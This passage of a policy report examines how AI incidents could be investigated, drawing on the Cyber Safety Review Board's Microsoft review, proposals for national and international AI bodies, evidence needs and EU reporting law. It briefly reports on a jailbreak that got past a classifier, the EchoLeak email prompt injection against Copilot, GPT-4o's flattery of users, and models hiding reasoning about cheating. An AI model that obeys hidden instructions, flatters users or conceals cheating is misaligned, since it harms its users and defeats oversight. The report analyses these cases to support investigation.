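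Microsoft answered the board's questions voluntarily, in briefings and in writing, and the board interviewed 20 organizations. This evidence was enough for the board to trace the intrusion to management decisions. Microsoft used to replace its consumer signing keys by hand, but stopped in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage. It had not automated the job or set up an alert for old keys, so a key it had planned to retire in March 2021 still worked in 2023. Google, Amazon and Oracle described their own protections to the board, which concluded that other providers had security controls that Microsoft lacked. The board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture "inadequate".

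The board also learned that a public statement by Microsoft was wrong. In September 2023, the company wrote on its blog that the hackers had most likely found the key in a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved when a program fails. Microsoft told the board in November that it had found no crash dump containing the key. It did not correct the blog post until March 12, 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about its plans to do so. Without the board, Microsoft's customers might have continued to believe that the company had found and fixed the cause.

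The board could not establish how or when the hackers got the key. Microsoft had investigated 46 hypotheses, including theft by an insider and a quantum computer that could break the encryption, but it did not have the logs to settle the question. The board also could not rule out that the hackers had taken other keys.

Subpoena power would not have filled these gaps, because the missing logs did not exist. When the board asked about correcting the blog post, Microsoft replied that describing its deliberations would reveal privileged communications with its lawyers. That objection would probably have held up against a subpoena too. The more serious weakness was that the board had no investigators to search Microsoft's systems. It had to take much of the company's account on trust, and could report only what Microsoft chose to reveal or what other witnesses happened to know.

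Microsoft also had strong reasons to cooperate. The victims included federal agencies that were its customers, and refusing would have looked very bad. A company with less to lose might have refused.

### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft made its most urgent repairs before DHS assigned the case to the board, so the board's review did not prompt them. By early July 2023 Microsoft had revoked the stolen key, fixed the flaw, replaced other signing keys and improved its monitoring. In November it announced a broader program, the Secure Future Initiative. It is unclear whether the board influenced the start of that program.

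The board more clearly influenced Microsoft's blog correction and its later security commitments. It recommended that Microsoft's chief executive and directors publish a plan for security reforms with deadlines, and hold senior managers accountable for meeting them. In May 2024 Microsoft said it was expanding its security initiative to include the board's recommendations, and would tie part of its top executives' pay to progress on security.

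The board also wanted cloud companies to stop charging extra for security logs. The State Department had discovered the intrusion only because it paid for a premium license that included a detailed log of mailbox access, and its staff had built an alert using that log. The Commerce Department had no such license. Microsoft turned on the extra logging after the intrusion but had not collected the earlier data, so Commerce could not fully assess what had happened. By the time the board reported, Microsoft had stopped reserving this kind of logging for customers who paid more.

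### Dismissal and attempts at revival

On January 20, 2025, the first day of President Trump's second term, the acting Secretary of Homeland Security dismissed all members of the department's advisory committees. In his memo, he cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources" and told members they were welcome to reapply, TechTarget reported. The department's AI Safety and Security Board also lost its members then, according to Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025).

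The Cyber Safety Review Board had been investigating Salt Typhoon, a China-linked campaign against American telecommunications networks. In May 2025, four Democratic senators wrote that the dismissals had effectively ended the investigation, and they asked DHS to revive the board. Garbarino wanted DHS to reconsider the board's structure before appointing anyone.

DHS had still not announced new members in November 2026, when outages hit Microsoft's email service, the FAA, JPMorgan Chase and the National Security Agency within six days. Microsoft wrote its own account of its outage, and the FAA investigated alongside the contractor that had been installing a router. Officials did not attribute any of the outages to hackers. The board's charter might still have allowed it to review them, because it defined a significant incident by the harm done and did not require an attacker. But Hanson pointed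 out that the board had never reviewed an accidental outage. Rosenzweig (2026), in *Quo iisti CSRB?*, called the board imperfect but argued that an independent account of the outages would have been more credible than the organizations' own.

Congress did not establish the board by statute, despite several chances. The Biden administration asked it to make the board permanent, and Representative Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, planned a bill after a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers worldwide in July 2024. In September 2026, Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, proposed a bill for an independent board with subpoena power. On November 17, Torres and Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, introduced a bill for a new board within CISA that would investigate both cyber and AI incidents. Both bills were in committee at the time of writing and will lapse unless Congress passes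 them by January 3, 2027.

### Lessons for an AI investigator

The board's clearest lesson is that any administration could shut down a body created by executive order to investigate AI incidents. An acting secretary stopped the board's work with a memo in the middle of an investigation. The President has also removed members of the NTSB, but that agency continues to investigate because a statute requires it to.

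The Microsoft review also suggests that an AI investigator would need record-keeping rules as well as subpoena power. The board recommended that cloud companies keep logs of access to a signing key for as long as the key is in use and at least two years afterward. The equivalent record for an AI agent is the transcript of its reasoning and actions during a run. If the developer deletes it, no later legal order can recover it.

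A review board can get industry expertise from witnesses instead of members. Google, Amazon and Oracle helped the Cyber Safety Review Board as witnesses, and rival AI developers could do the same for an AI investigator without voting on its findings. They would still have an interest in making a competitor look careless, so investigators would need enough expertise to check their testimony.

Some of the difficulties Rosenzweig foresaw would matter less in investigations of AI incidents. Hackers try to hide what they did, and the evidence may be on computers that investigators cannot reach. When an AI agent exceeds its limits without an attacker's help, its developer may have a full transcript and can run the same model again under similar conditions. Investigators would then have a much better chance of establishing what the model did, though they might still struggle to explain why. This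 advantage shrinks if a criminal misuses a model, especially one running on the criminal's own computers.

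## Proposals for national and international AI bodies, 2023 and 2024

While the Cyber Safety Review Board was still examining hacks, other researchers began to design public bodies for AI. Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, proposals came from think tanks, universities, the United Nations and people at AI companies. The national plans mostly dealt with how a government would learn of an AI incident, and some also considered who would investigate it. The international plans focused on preventing harm through common standards, inspections or shared scientific advice.

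### The CSET plan for an American agency

In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) called for an independent American agency to investigate AI incidents. They wrote for CSET, the Georgetown research group that had published Arnold and Toner's *AI Accidents* three years earlier. By 2024, China had adopted rules that required AI companies to report some problems, and the European Union, Brazil and Canada had proposed their own, but Dixon and Frase found no comparable effort in the United States.

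Dixon and Frase proposed three ways to report an incident. Companies and others responsible for AI systems would have to report certain incidents and could report others voluntarily, while members of the public could report harm they had seen or suffered. A central authority would set minimum requirements for the information in a report, and individual agencies would add requirements for their own fields. Dixon and Frase feared that without shared minimum requirements, AI incident reporting would have the same problem as error reporting in American hospitals, where each state defines reportable errors differently and nobody can add up the results.

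Much of their evidence compares compulsory with voluntary reporting. New York State required hospitals to report adverse events and recorded 11,028 between 1998 and 2003. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals nationally, relied on voluntary reports and received only 176 from New York over a similar period. Definitions probably explain part of this gap, because the Joint Commission asked only about events that caused death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm. But definitions alone can't easily explain a difference of more than sixty to one.

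The figures for partly automated cars suggest the same, though less clearly. NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver assistance between 2016 and 2021. In 2021 it ordered manufacturers to report such crashes, and it recorded 522 in less than two years. The order cannot account for the whole increase, because the earlier figure is for investigations rather than reports and the number of these cars was growing.

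The recommendation for an investigation agency is only two paragraphs long. The agency would act when a "significant" AI incident occurred, but Dixon and Frase left the definition of "significant" to a future standard classification of incidents. They defined an AI incident as an event in which someone suffers tangible or intangible harm directly linked to an AI system's behavior, so a near miss would not trigger an inquiry.

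Intangible harm includes discrimination, and Dixon and Frase criticized a federal advisory committee for wanting reports only of physical or other concrete damage. Their agency could therefore have investigated the biased decisions that Shneiderman's proposed board was meant to cover. But if the threshold of "significant" meant a single severe event, the agency would miss harms that show up only in statistics, like the undiagnosed skin cancers in Arnold and Toner's hypothetical case.

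In each inquiry, the agency would look for the root cause and recommend safety measures, including new regulations. Dixon and Frase also wanted the government to require developers to build systems that would let investigators find out what had happened. They suggested something like a flight recorder, which might save a "snapshot" of the model's technical data or information about its surroundings at the time of the incident. Such a rule would address the problem that defeated the Cyber Safety Review Board in the Microsoft case, where the logs it needed did not exist.

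Investigators would need to obtain these records, but Dixon and Frase did not propose a subpoena power, a right to enter a company's premises or a penalty for refusing to cooperate. They expected companies to object that recorders would expose trade secrets and create security risks. They advised policymakers to address these concerns thoroughly to avoid pushback, but did not say how. They also did not specify who would appoint the agency's leaders, who would fund it, or whether victims could use its findings in court.

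Their agency's purpose also differs slightly from the NTSB's. They wanted it to find the cause of an incident, but also to help limit the damage and "keep AI actors accountable." Accountability is compatible with a safety investigation if it only means publicity, since the NTSB's own reports can be very embarrassing. But if it means penalties, companies would have good reason to tell the investigators as little as possible.

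Dixon and Frase said they would work out the details of the reporting system in a later paper. They wanted Congress and the agencies to start while the stakes were still fairly low, and pointed to how nuclear accidents had eroded public support for nuclear power. Germany's parliament voted to phase out the country's reactors soon after the Fukushima disaster in Japan. AI companies might find this argument persuasive, because an accident at one could turn the public against all of them.

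### Plans that relied on existing agencies

In *AI incident reporting*, a 2024 paper for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank, Shaffer Shane recommended that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) build its own capacity to monitor, investigate and respond to AI incidents. DSIT is the British ministry in charge of AI policy, and Shane did not recommend creating a new investigator alongside it.

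Shaffer Shane counted more than 10,000 AI safety incidents recorded by news outlets since 2014, but the ministry had no central, up-to-date picture of them. He expected British regulators to collect some reports in their own fields but to miss new kinds of harm from the most advanced models. He told the Guardian that this gap was leaving the government "blind", according to Computing's *UK needs system to record AI misuse and mistakes, says thinktank*. He wanted officials to respond quickly to a major incident and then investigate its root causes, so that other sectors could learn from it.

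He recommended starting with the government's own use of AI in public services, perhaps by extending an existing transparency standard to cover incidents. He also recommended that DSIT ask regulators and experts where the worst gaps were, and build up its staff, possibly with a pilot database. The government could have begun all three steps quickly and cheaply. None includes a new legal power to obtain a company's records.

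The plan's weakness is its investigators' lack of independence. Shaffer Shane's examples of failures in public services include software that wrongly cuts off someone's benefits or misgrades students' exams. To investigate such failures, DSIT would have had to examine other parts of the government, and sometimes its own policies. Congress separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation to avoid this kind of conflict.

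Another British think tank, the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), proposed an Advanced AI Monitoring Hub around the time of the government's AI summit in November 2023. According to IPPR's *UK's global AI summit risks being viewed as missed opportunity by history*, the hub would supervise AI companies, study how people were using their systems, and try to detect harm early. It would also work with similar bodies abroad, as financial regulators do. Such a hub might know a great deal about a company before an incident, but if it then led the inquiry, it would have to judge whether its own supervision had failed.

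In *Message Incoming*, published three months after the CSET paper, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) proposed a voluntary reporting hub for the United States. They wanted Congress to place it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards. Because NIST does not regulate companies, they hoped that companies would confide in it, as pilots do in the confidential reporting system that NASA runs for the FAA. Employees who reported a credible threat would get legal protection from retaliation.

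The hub would have accepted reports of hazards as well as incidents, so a company could have reported that its model had a dangerous new capability before anyone was harmed, which falls outside the CSET definition. Its staff could have followed up credible reports and passed them to other departments, but Croxton and colleagues did not propose an independent investigation. They estimated that the hub would cost $10 million to $25 million a year. The NTSB costs about $145 million a year to run. That covers investigations in every kind of transportation, but it gives some idea of how much more expensive it is to investigate incidents than to collect reports.

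*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reviews the literature and finds that researchers generally favored incident reporting, but proposed systems whose designs and goals differed and sometimes conflicted.

### What the international bodies were for

In spring 2023 three of OpenAI's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, suggested that efforts to build superintelligence might need a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, soon supported the idea. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recounts his support and predicts that the world will end up with several overlapping institutions instead of one.

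In 2023, a group including researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities published *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). The paper lists eight jobs that an international institution might do. These include research on AI safety, setting standards, monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as computer chips, but not investigating incidents.

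"International Institutions for Advanced AI" grouped the work of international AI governance into four possible institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would assess the opportunities and risks, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate science. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help governments apply them and perhaps check that they complied. A Frontier AI Collaborative would spread access to advanced systems, particularly in poorer countries, and an AI Safety Project would bring leading researchers together to make AI safer.

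The Governance Organization comes closest to an investigator. In its mildest form, it would rely on governments to report on themselves. A stronger version would review national regulation, as ICAO does in aviation, and the strongest would inspect large data centers. Inspectors who check compliance might also be able to collect evidence after an incident, but Ho and colleagues did not give them that task. They warned that more intrusive monitoring would make it harder to get states to agree.

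Some of the other proposed institutions would deal with incidents only indirectly. The Collaborative might use its own AI to spot failures in systems already in use. The Safety Project would study advanced models directly, though Ho and colleagues doubted that developers would give it enough access. An incident investigator could face the same problem. If companies hesitate to open their models to researchers who want to help them, they will probably be more reluctant after an embarrassing failure.

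*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. The organization would set minimum standards, which each government would write into its own law and enforce. It would then check whether each country had adopted the standards and could enforce them. It resembles ICAO in that it would set rules and audit states, which is one of the two things people may mean by an "ICAO-style" body.

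Trade restrictions would enforce the standards. Participating countries would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting advanced chips to those countries. The organization might make imposing these restrictions a condition of certification. A country that failed to impose them would then risk losing its own certificate, so enforcement would no longer depend on each government's political will to punish offenders.

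Within each country, a national regulator would license large data centers, the largest models and the companies that trained those models. One suggested threshold for a model was 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations in training. Developers would have to tell the regulator about their methods, data and hardware before training began. Data centers would have to report customers who were training such models or using them for high-risk purposes. The international organization would monitor a company directly only if the company's home government asked, most likely because the country was too small to build its own regulator.

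Trager and colleagues wanted to keep the international body away from the leading companies because its staff would learn how the best models worked, and could leak this knowledge or lose it to hackers. They noted that rival states might also use the monitoring to spy, as some are believed to have done through the IAEA. This is a serious objection to any international investigator, because the files that explain a failure may contain these secrets. It would apply less to an inquiry that needed only the transcript of one run and the developer's earlier test results.

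Trager and colleagues also quoted an argument on the other side. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared his inspectors to elevator inspectors, since people might have less trust in an inspection done by the building's owner. Trager and colleagues used this comparison to explain why a government might invite the organization in. The comparison applies at least as well to a government that investigates its own country's most valuable company.

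The Carnegie Council's *A Framework for the International Governance of AI* (2023) proposed a Global AI Observatory that would keep four registries, covering harmful incidents, new and expected uses of AI, the testing and updating of AI systems, and the origins of their data, code and models. The Council, an ethics institute unrelated to the Carnegie Endowment, wanted the observatory to update its reports almost in real time so that governments could act before harm spread. A separate body would have limited powers to enforce standards. The Council admitted that its outline left many questions open, including how to keep these institutions neutral.

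In *The world needs a global AI observatory*, Mulgan, Malone and colleagues described the incident database in more detail. Each record would cover what the system was for, how people used it, and how its developer had trained and tested it. If developers supplied this information, the records would be more informative than the press reports in the AI Incident Database. The observatory would also encourage whistleblowers, on the model of American programs that reward employees for reporting wrongdoing. It would leave governments to decide what to do.

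In October 2023 Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023) outlined another body modeled on the IPCC in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was a co-author. The proposal described the panel's initial work as "purely fact-finding", but the facts concerned the general state of AI, such as what models could do, how fast they were improving and what risks they posed. The panel would have no regulatory authority. It would protect companies' intellectual property so that they felt comfortable sharing detailed information.

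### One failure in three countries

A hypothetical case illustrates the differences. A company in state A trains a model, a cloud provider in state B runs it, and a hospital in state C uses it as an agent to manage appointments. One weekend the agent cancels several hundred urgent scans, and some patients die before the staff notice.

Investigators would need evidence from all three countries. The hospital has its instructions to the agent, records of the canceled appointments and staff who remember what happened. The cloud provider may have the transcript and the server logs. Only the developer can show how it trained and tested the model, and whether its employees already knew about the fault.

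| Body | What it would do | Could it demand the developer's records in state A? |
|---|---|---|
| Agency in state C on the CSET plan | Investigate, if the failure counts as significant | No power proposed |
| Ministry in state C on the CLTR plan | Coordinate the response, then look for root causes | No power proposed |
| Commission on Frontier AI | Perhaps discuss the case in a scientific assessment | No |
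| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Perhaps check whether state A follows agreed standards | Only if state A had accepted inspections |
| International AI Organization | Review whether states A and B still deserve certification | Only if state A had asked it to monitor the company |
| Global AI Observatory | Record the incident and warn other countries | No |
| International Panel on AI Safety | Perhaps use the case in a report on risks | No, it would have to ask |

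State C could establish much on its own. Its investigators could interview the staff, read the hospital's instructions and perhaps test the agent again under similar conditions. They might find that the hospital had given the agent too much authority. But if the fault lay in the model, they would need documents from abroad. State C could pass a law that made cooperation a condition of selling AI there, and a developer might comply if the market was large enough, but a small country would have little leverage.

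A CSET-style agency in state A would have a much better chance of getting the records if legislators gave it subpoena power. But the deaths happened abroad, and Dixon and Frase, who wrote about American policy, did not say whether an American agency should investigate harm in another country or share its findings with foreign investigators.

Under the International AI Organization, state C would have no right to see the evidence other governments held. The regulator in state A would already have the developer's description of its training methods and data before any inquiry began, and the one in state B might have reports from the data center. State C could complain that state A was regulating its companies badly, and state A might eventually lose its certificate. Other countries would then stop importing state A's AI. That is a powerful threat, but carrying it out would punish a whole industry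 for one failure, and it would not help the hospital find out why the agent had canceled the scans.

The developer might also fear a lawsuit, since Trager and colleagues wanted governments to create new forms of liability alongside the licenses. Without a safe harbor like the one that keeps NTSB reports out of civil trials, the developer's lawyers would probably advise it to say as little as possible.

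The observatory could help in a more modest way. If a hospital elsewhere had reported the same fault, state C's investigators could find the record and ask what the developer did about it. An employee of the developer might also tell the observatory about an internal test that the company had not mentioned. Investigators would then know what to ask for, though the tip would not give them a right to it. In the TWA 800 inquiry, such a tip might have led the NTSB to Boeing's fuel tank study sooner.

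The panel on AI safety might know even more about the developer's models, because companies would share information with it in confidence. But it could hardly use this information to investigate one of those companies, because the others would see that they might be investigated next and stop sharing.

Aviation solves this problem by having the countries work together. Under Annex 13, state C would lead the investigation, and state A could take part as the home of the designer and manufacturer. State A would usually have its own investigator with power over the manufacturer, as in the 737 MAX case. None of the AI proposals in the table included such an arrangement.

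### Proposals that went further

The international proposals of these years seem mostly to have been for bodies that would set standards or gather scientific evidence, leaving investigation to states. *International AI Institutions*, a review by the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), sorts 49 proposals for new international AI institutions, some from well before 2023, into seven models. Incident investigation is not one of the seven. The nearest is "stabilization and emergency response", for which LawAI found relatively few proposals.

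However, they found many proposals for enforcement that went well beyond standards and science. OpenAI's founders wanted an authority that could inspect AI systems, require audits and restrict their use. Guest proposed an agency that would make on-site inspections and check activity through mechanisms built into computer chips. Whitfield suggested an inspection regime aimed particularly at military AI. All of these inspectors would look for broken rules, whether or not anything had gone wrong. Their access would be very useful after an incident, but a safety investigator would still have to explain what happened even if inspectors found that the company had followed every rule.

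Chesterman's proposal is the clearest exception. He wanted an International Artificial Intelligence Agency with the forensic ability to identify who was responsible for a "rogue" AI system. It would also share information about such systems and give early warning of emergencies. This agency would at least examine the evidence after a failure, but it would do so to trace responsibility, which safety investigators deliberately leave to others. In the hospital case, its main forensic question would already be answered, because everyone would know whose model it was.

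A few other proposals covered warnings and emergencies. Gutierrez suggested international alerts about dangerous AI, modeled on Interpol's notices about wanted people, with an arbitration board where developers could challenge them. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes a workshop where participants discussed a database of international security incidents caused by AI models. They also compared a possible AI incident-response body to the emergency teams that deal with cyberattacks. Such teams need to know enough about the cause to stop the damage, but investigators may need to know much more to prevent the next incident.

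The United Nations also considered AI incidents but did not propose a body to investigate them. The interim version of *Governing AI for Humanity*, published in December 2023 by an advisory body to the Secretary-General, lists "Monitor risks, report incidents, coordinate emergency response" among the functions that international institutions should perform. The final version, published in September 2024, reflects a majority consensus of the advisory body's members. It makes seven main recommendations: a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange for standards, a network to build expertise, a global fund, a framework for data and an AI office within the UN. None of them is for a body to report on or investigate incidents.

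Most of these proposed bodies would not have investigated incidents. Trager and colleagues deliberately left oversight to each company's home government, and gave reasons, but most of the other proposals did not address who would investigate. As a result, hardly anyone tried to answer the objection about trade secrets or worked out how one country could get evidence from another.

One reason may be that the proposals borrowed from institutions built for other purposes. The IPCC assesses research and the IAEA checks for the diversion of nuclear material, so neither offers much guidance on finding the cause of an accident. ICAO does have rules for accident investigation, but the proposals cited it mostly as an example of how to set standards and audit governments. *Beyond Training* (2026), a later study of how to govern AI models in use, says that none of Ho and colleagues' four institutions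 matches the study's own precedents in finance, medicine and aviation. It favors a suggestion by the researcher Chatzipanagiotis that the European Union separate incident reporting from liability and create independent investigation authorities.

The IAEA's history also suggests that an international inspector would take decades to become effective. Critics cited in the LawAI review point out that the agency began in 1957, adopted its first safeguards document in 1961, and gained stronger powers to verify what states told it only in 1997. At the same pace, an AI body founded in 2023 would reach that stage in 2063.

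## Detailed designs and the first reporting laws, 2025 to mid-2026

In 2025 researchers began to work out which records an investigator would need and how to make a company hand them over. Most of the plans from 2023 and 2024 had not specified either. Around the same time, the European Union and California started requiring the developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents, but left the developers to do most of the investigating.

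### An incident regime for national security

In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) designed a compulsory American incident system for the most advanced models available to the public. He worked at Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous behavior. The system would cover only threats to national security, such as attacks on critical infrastructure, help with making biological weapons, and loss of control of an AI system.

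Before releasing a model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that the model does not pose such a threat. For example, a developer might claim that its model cannot help a novice find and exploit software flaws, and support this with a trial in which novices did no better with the model than without it. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in the case. If the developer discovered that someone was using the model to plan an attack on an electrical substation, it would have to report this even if the attack never took place.

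This definition covers many near misses and settles in advance much of the argument about what to report. Ortega compared it with a definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which covers events that "could plausibly lead to" serious harm. An on-call engineer who knows nothing about water treatment plants might struggle to apply that test to an attack on one. Under Ortega's definition, however, a company could reduce its reporting by claiming less. He suggested that the government review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. He left open how much an event must weaken a claim to count. People constantly find small ways around models' safeguards, so a low threshold could swamp the agency with reports.

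The developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, through an emergency phone line or a short form. American laboratories already have to tell the National Institutes of Health within 24 hours when a genetically engineered organism escapes containment. If the danger continued, the agency would coordinate the response, perhaps by helping electricity companies restore power.

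After the emergency, the agency could use its "intelligence-gathering" authority to obtain whatever it needed for a root cause analysis, including the developer's documents and test results, extensive use of the model, and some access to the model's internal workings. It could also use its "security-strengthening" authority to order all relevant developers, including those not involved in the incident, to improve their safeguards.

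Ortega illustrated both powers with a hypothetical case in which a criminal uses a model to write deceptive emails to employees of an electricity grid. The developer calls the agency six hours after finding out, and the agency warns the grid. Twenty days after the report, investigators begin a root cause analysis and obtain the full log of the criminal's requests and the model's reasoning and output. They learn that the criminal had found a new way past a classifier, a smaller model that screens requests. They vary the prompts and watch how the model's output probabilities change to work out which parts of the prompt defeated the safeguards. The agency then orders developers to include this type of attack in their national security cases and to test new models against a set of similar prompts before release.

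### Whether an investigator should give orders

The NTSB could have made the same findings but, as Ortega acknowledged, could not have issued those orders. A closer precedent for his agency is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which both regulates American nuclear plants and investigates incidents at them. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, it stationed at least two of its staff at every plant.

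There is a decent case for having one body both investigate AI incidents and regulate developers. The United States has no equivalent of the FAA to receive an AI investigator's recommendations, and the NTSB's experience after the Washington collision suggests that even an established regulator may resist them. Waiting for companies to act voluntarily could also be dangerous, because a trick that defeats one developer's safeguards may work on a competitor's. But a combined body may still be slow. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which does both jobs, took until 1980 to adopt new fire safety rules after a serious fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in 1975.

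The main objection is that the agency would have the same conflict of interest that led Congress to separate the NTSB from the Department of Transportation. If a second criminal got past the safeguards of a model that had passed all the agency's new tests, the agency would have to judge whether its own tests were inadequate, and perhaps whether it should have accepted the developer's national security case. Developers might also be less candid with investigators who could respond to an admission with an expensive order.

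Ortega justified each part of his design by pointing to something similar in another dangerous industry. This is a reasonable argument for having both a power to investigate and a power to give orders, but it does not establish that one agency should hold both, because aviation, one of his examples, separates them. An independent agency could investigate, and a regulator could give orders and face a deadline for acting on the investigator's findings. Congress would then have to create or expand two agencies, which would be harder than creating one.

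The design has other gaps. Ortega did not consider whether the agency would have the technical skill to investigate incidents. The system would not cover incidents involving unreleased models, though he noted that the same kind of security case could cover internal use. He also did not require the agency to publish its findings. Some would have to stay secret, since a published account of how a criminal defeated a safeguard could help others do the same. But the NTSB gets much of its influence from publicity, and other developers and the public would learn little from unpublished findings.

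### The evidence an investigator needs

A legal right to evidence is of limited use if investigators do not know what to ask for or the developer has already deleted the evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) starts from the possible causes of an incident and identifies the records that could reveal them.

They grouped the causes into three types. System factors come from how the developer built the agent, including its training data, its standing instructions and its scaffolding (the software that connects the model to its users and tools). Contextual factors come from a particular use, such as an ambiguous request or a web page containing malicious instructions. Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. The term describes the agent's behavior and does not assume that it thinks like a person. System and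 contextual factors lead to cognitive errors, which are the most direct cause of the incident.

| Evidence | What it includes | What it can show about the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs: inputs | The user's request, and web pages or emails the agent read | Whether the request was unclear or outside text misled the agent |
| Activity logs: reasoning and actions | The model's written reasoning, responses and planned actions | Signs of all three types of cause, including the step at which the agent went wrong |
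| Activity logs: scaffolding | Records from filters and other software around the model | Whether this software failed |
| System documentation | Training methods and data, test results, and a list of changes in each version | Whether the developer's choices, or a recent change, made the failure more likely |
| System access | The same version of the model, with the same settings | Whether the failure happens again, and under what conditions |
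| Tool information | The tools' versions, permissions, errors and state before and after use | Whether a tool malfunctioned or gave the agent more access than it needed |

A security flaw called EchoLeak shows why these records matter. In 2025 researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI office assistant, reveal confidential data without its user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw. Ezell and colleagues could tell from public information that Copilot's filters had missed both the malicious instructions and the outgoing data. But they could not tell whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the attacker's instructions from the user's, or had distinguished them and obeyed the attacker's anyway. Those two faults might need different repairs. Copilot's logs and reasoning could help settle the question, and a record of Microsoft's changes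 would help outsiders judge whether its fix was adequate.

Even complete records may not be enough to explain an incident. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, which then began to flatter users excessively. OpenAI had all the documentation and could run any version of the model, but still offered only the hypothesis that several changes, which had looked beneficial on their own, may have caused the problem together. To test that hypothesis, an outside investigator might need the company to rebuild the model without some of the changes, which is a much bigger demand than asking for documents.

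Investigators would also have to compare a model's written reasoning with what the agent did, because the reasoning does not always reflect how the model reached its answer. For example, penalizing a model in training for reasoning about cheating can teach it to hide that reasoning and keep cheating. Investigators might have to get the reasoning from the developer, because some customers never see it in full. According to *Beyond Training*, OpenAI gave its customers only summaries.

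The most basic problem is that companies delete logs. In 2025 Anthropic kept its business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI let some approved customers opt out of storage altogether. By 2026, Google's cloud service required logs to be kept for 60 days for certain advanced models, including some of Anthropic's, whatever the developer's own policy. Two months may be long enough to investigate a dramatic failure, but a pattern of wrong medical advice could take years to emerge.

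Ezell and colleagues recommended that companies store complete logs for an initial period and keep them longer when an investigation might follow. Companies could also keep logs longer for riskier uses, such as agents that make purchases or financial decisions. Because logs contain personal information, the first report could include a redacted version while the company kept the full one for investigators. This seems a sensible compromise, though hackers could still steal the private conversations in the full logs.

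### Who should receive reports

Investigators also need to hear about incidents in the first place. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* divides the design of a reporting system into seven choices:

1. whether its goal is to learn from incidents or to hold companies accountable
2. who submits reports and who receives them
3. whether it covers safety, security or violations of rights
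4. whether it covers only actual harm or also near misses and hazards
5. whether reporting is compulsory
6. whether reporters can remain anonymous or confidential
7. what happens after a report, such as an audit, a penalty or the sharing of lessons

The study then examines reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Mandatory reports usually go to regulators, while agencies without regulatory power tend to run voluntary systems meant for learning. Few systems try to combine enforcement with learning, because the prospect of a fine discourages the candid reports that learning requires.

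Reporting to a regulator has advantages. One study cited in the review found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by about 10 percent on average, possibly because companies took more care. But a regulator may not want to hear about failures that make its own work look bad. Agencies that do not regulate have less reason to discourage reports, and companies have less to fear from them. According to the review, the NTSB is one such agency, and companies cooperate with it partly to get access to information about the accident.

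The best-known voluntary system is the one NASA has run for the FAA since 1975. It has received more than two million reports, and with some exceptions the FAA cannot use them to punish anyone. NASA also runs a similar system for railroads, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some of those later left because they thought it ineffective, so a trusted recipient is evidently not enough to get companies to take part. AI developers may be more like the railroads, since they compete intensely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Labor unions also help run some of the FAA's other reporting programs, and AI developers have almost no unions.

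Near misses are a strong reason to have a voluntary channel anyway. In one hospital study, 82 percent of reported safety incidents caused no harm, and less than 1 percent caused major harm. An investigator that heard only about disasters would miss most of the warnings. The evidence from the nine industries seems to favor two channels: compulsory reports of serious harm to a regulator, and confidential reports of near misses to an agency that cannot punish anyone. Either agency could refer important cases to an investigator.

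### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Near misses do not count. Article 73 applies to "high-risk" systems, such as some of those used in education or the courts. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The European Commission's draft guidance (2025) covers only high-risk systems.

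Under Article 73, the company that supplies a high-risk system must notify a national authority within 15 days of learning about a serious incident, according to the law firm Freshfields. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of infrastructure or a widespread infringement of the law. The company can send an incomplete report first and the details later. The company itself must then investigate the incident, assess the risk and correct the problem. Until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Article 73 also requires the company to cooperate with the authorities during this investigation, according to the text on ai-act-law.eu.

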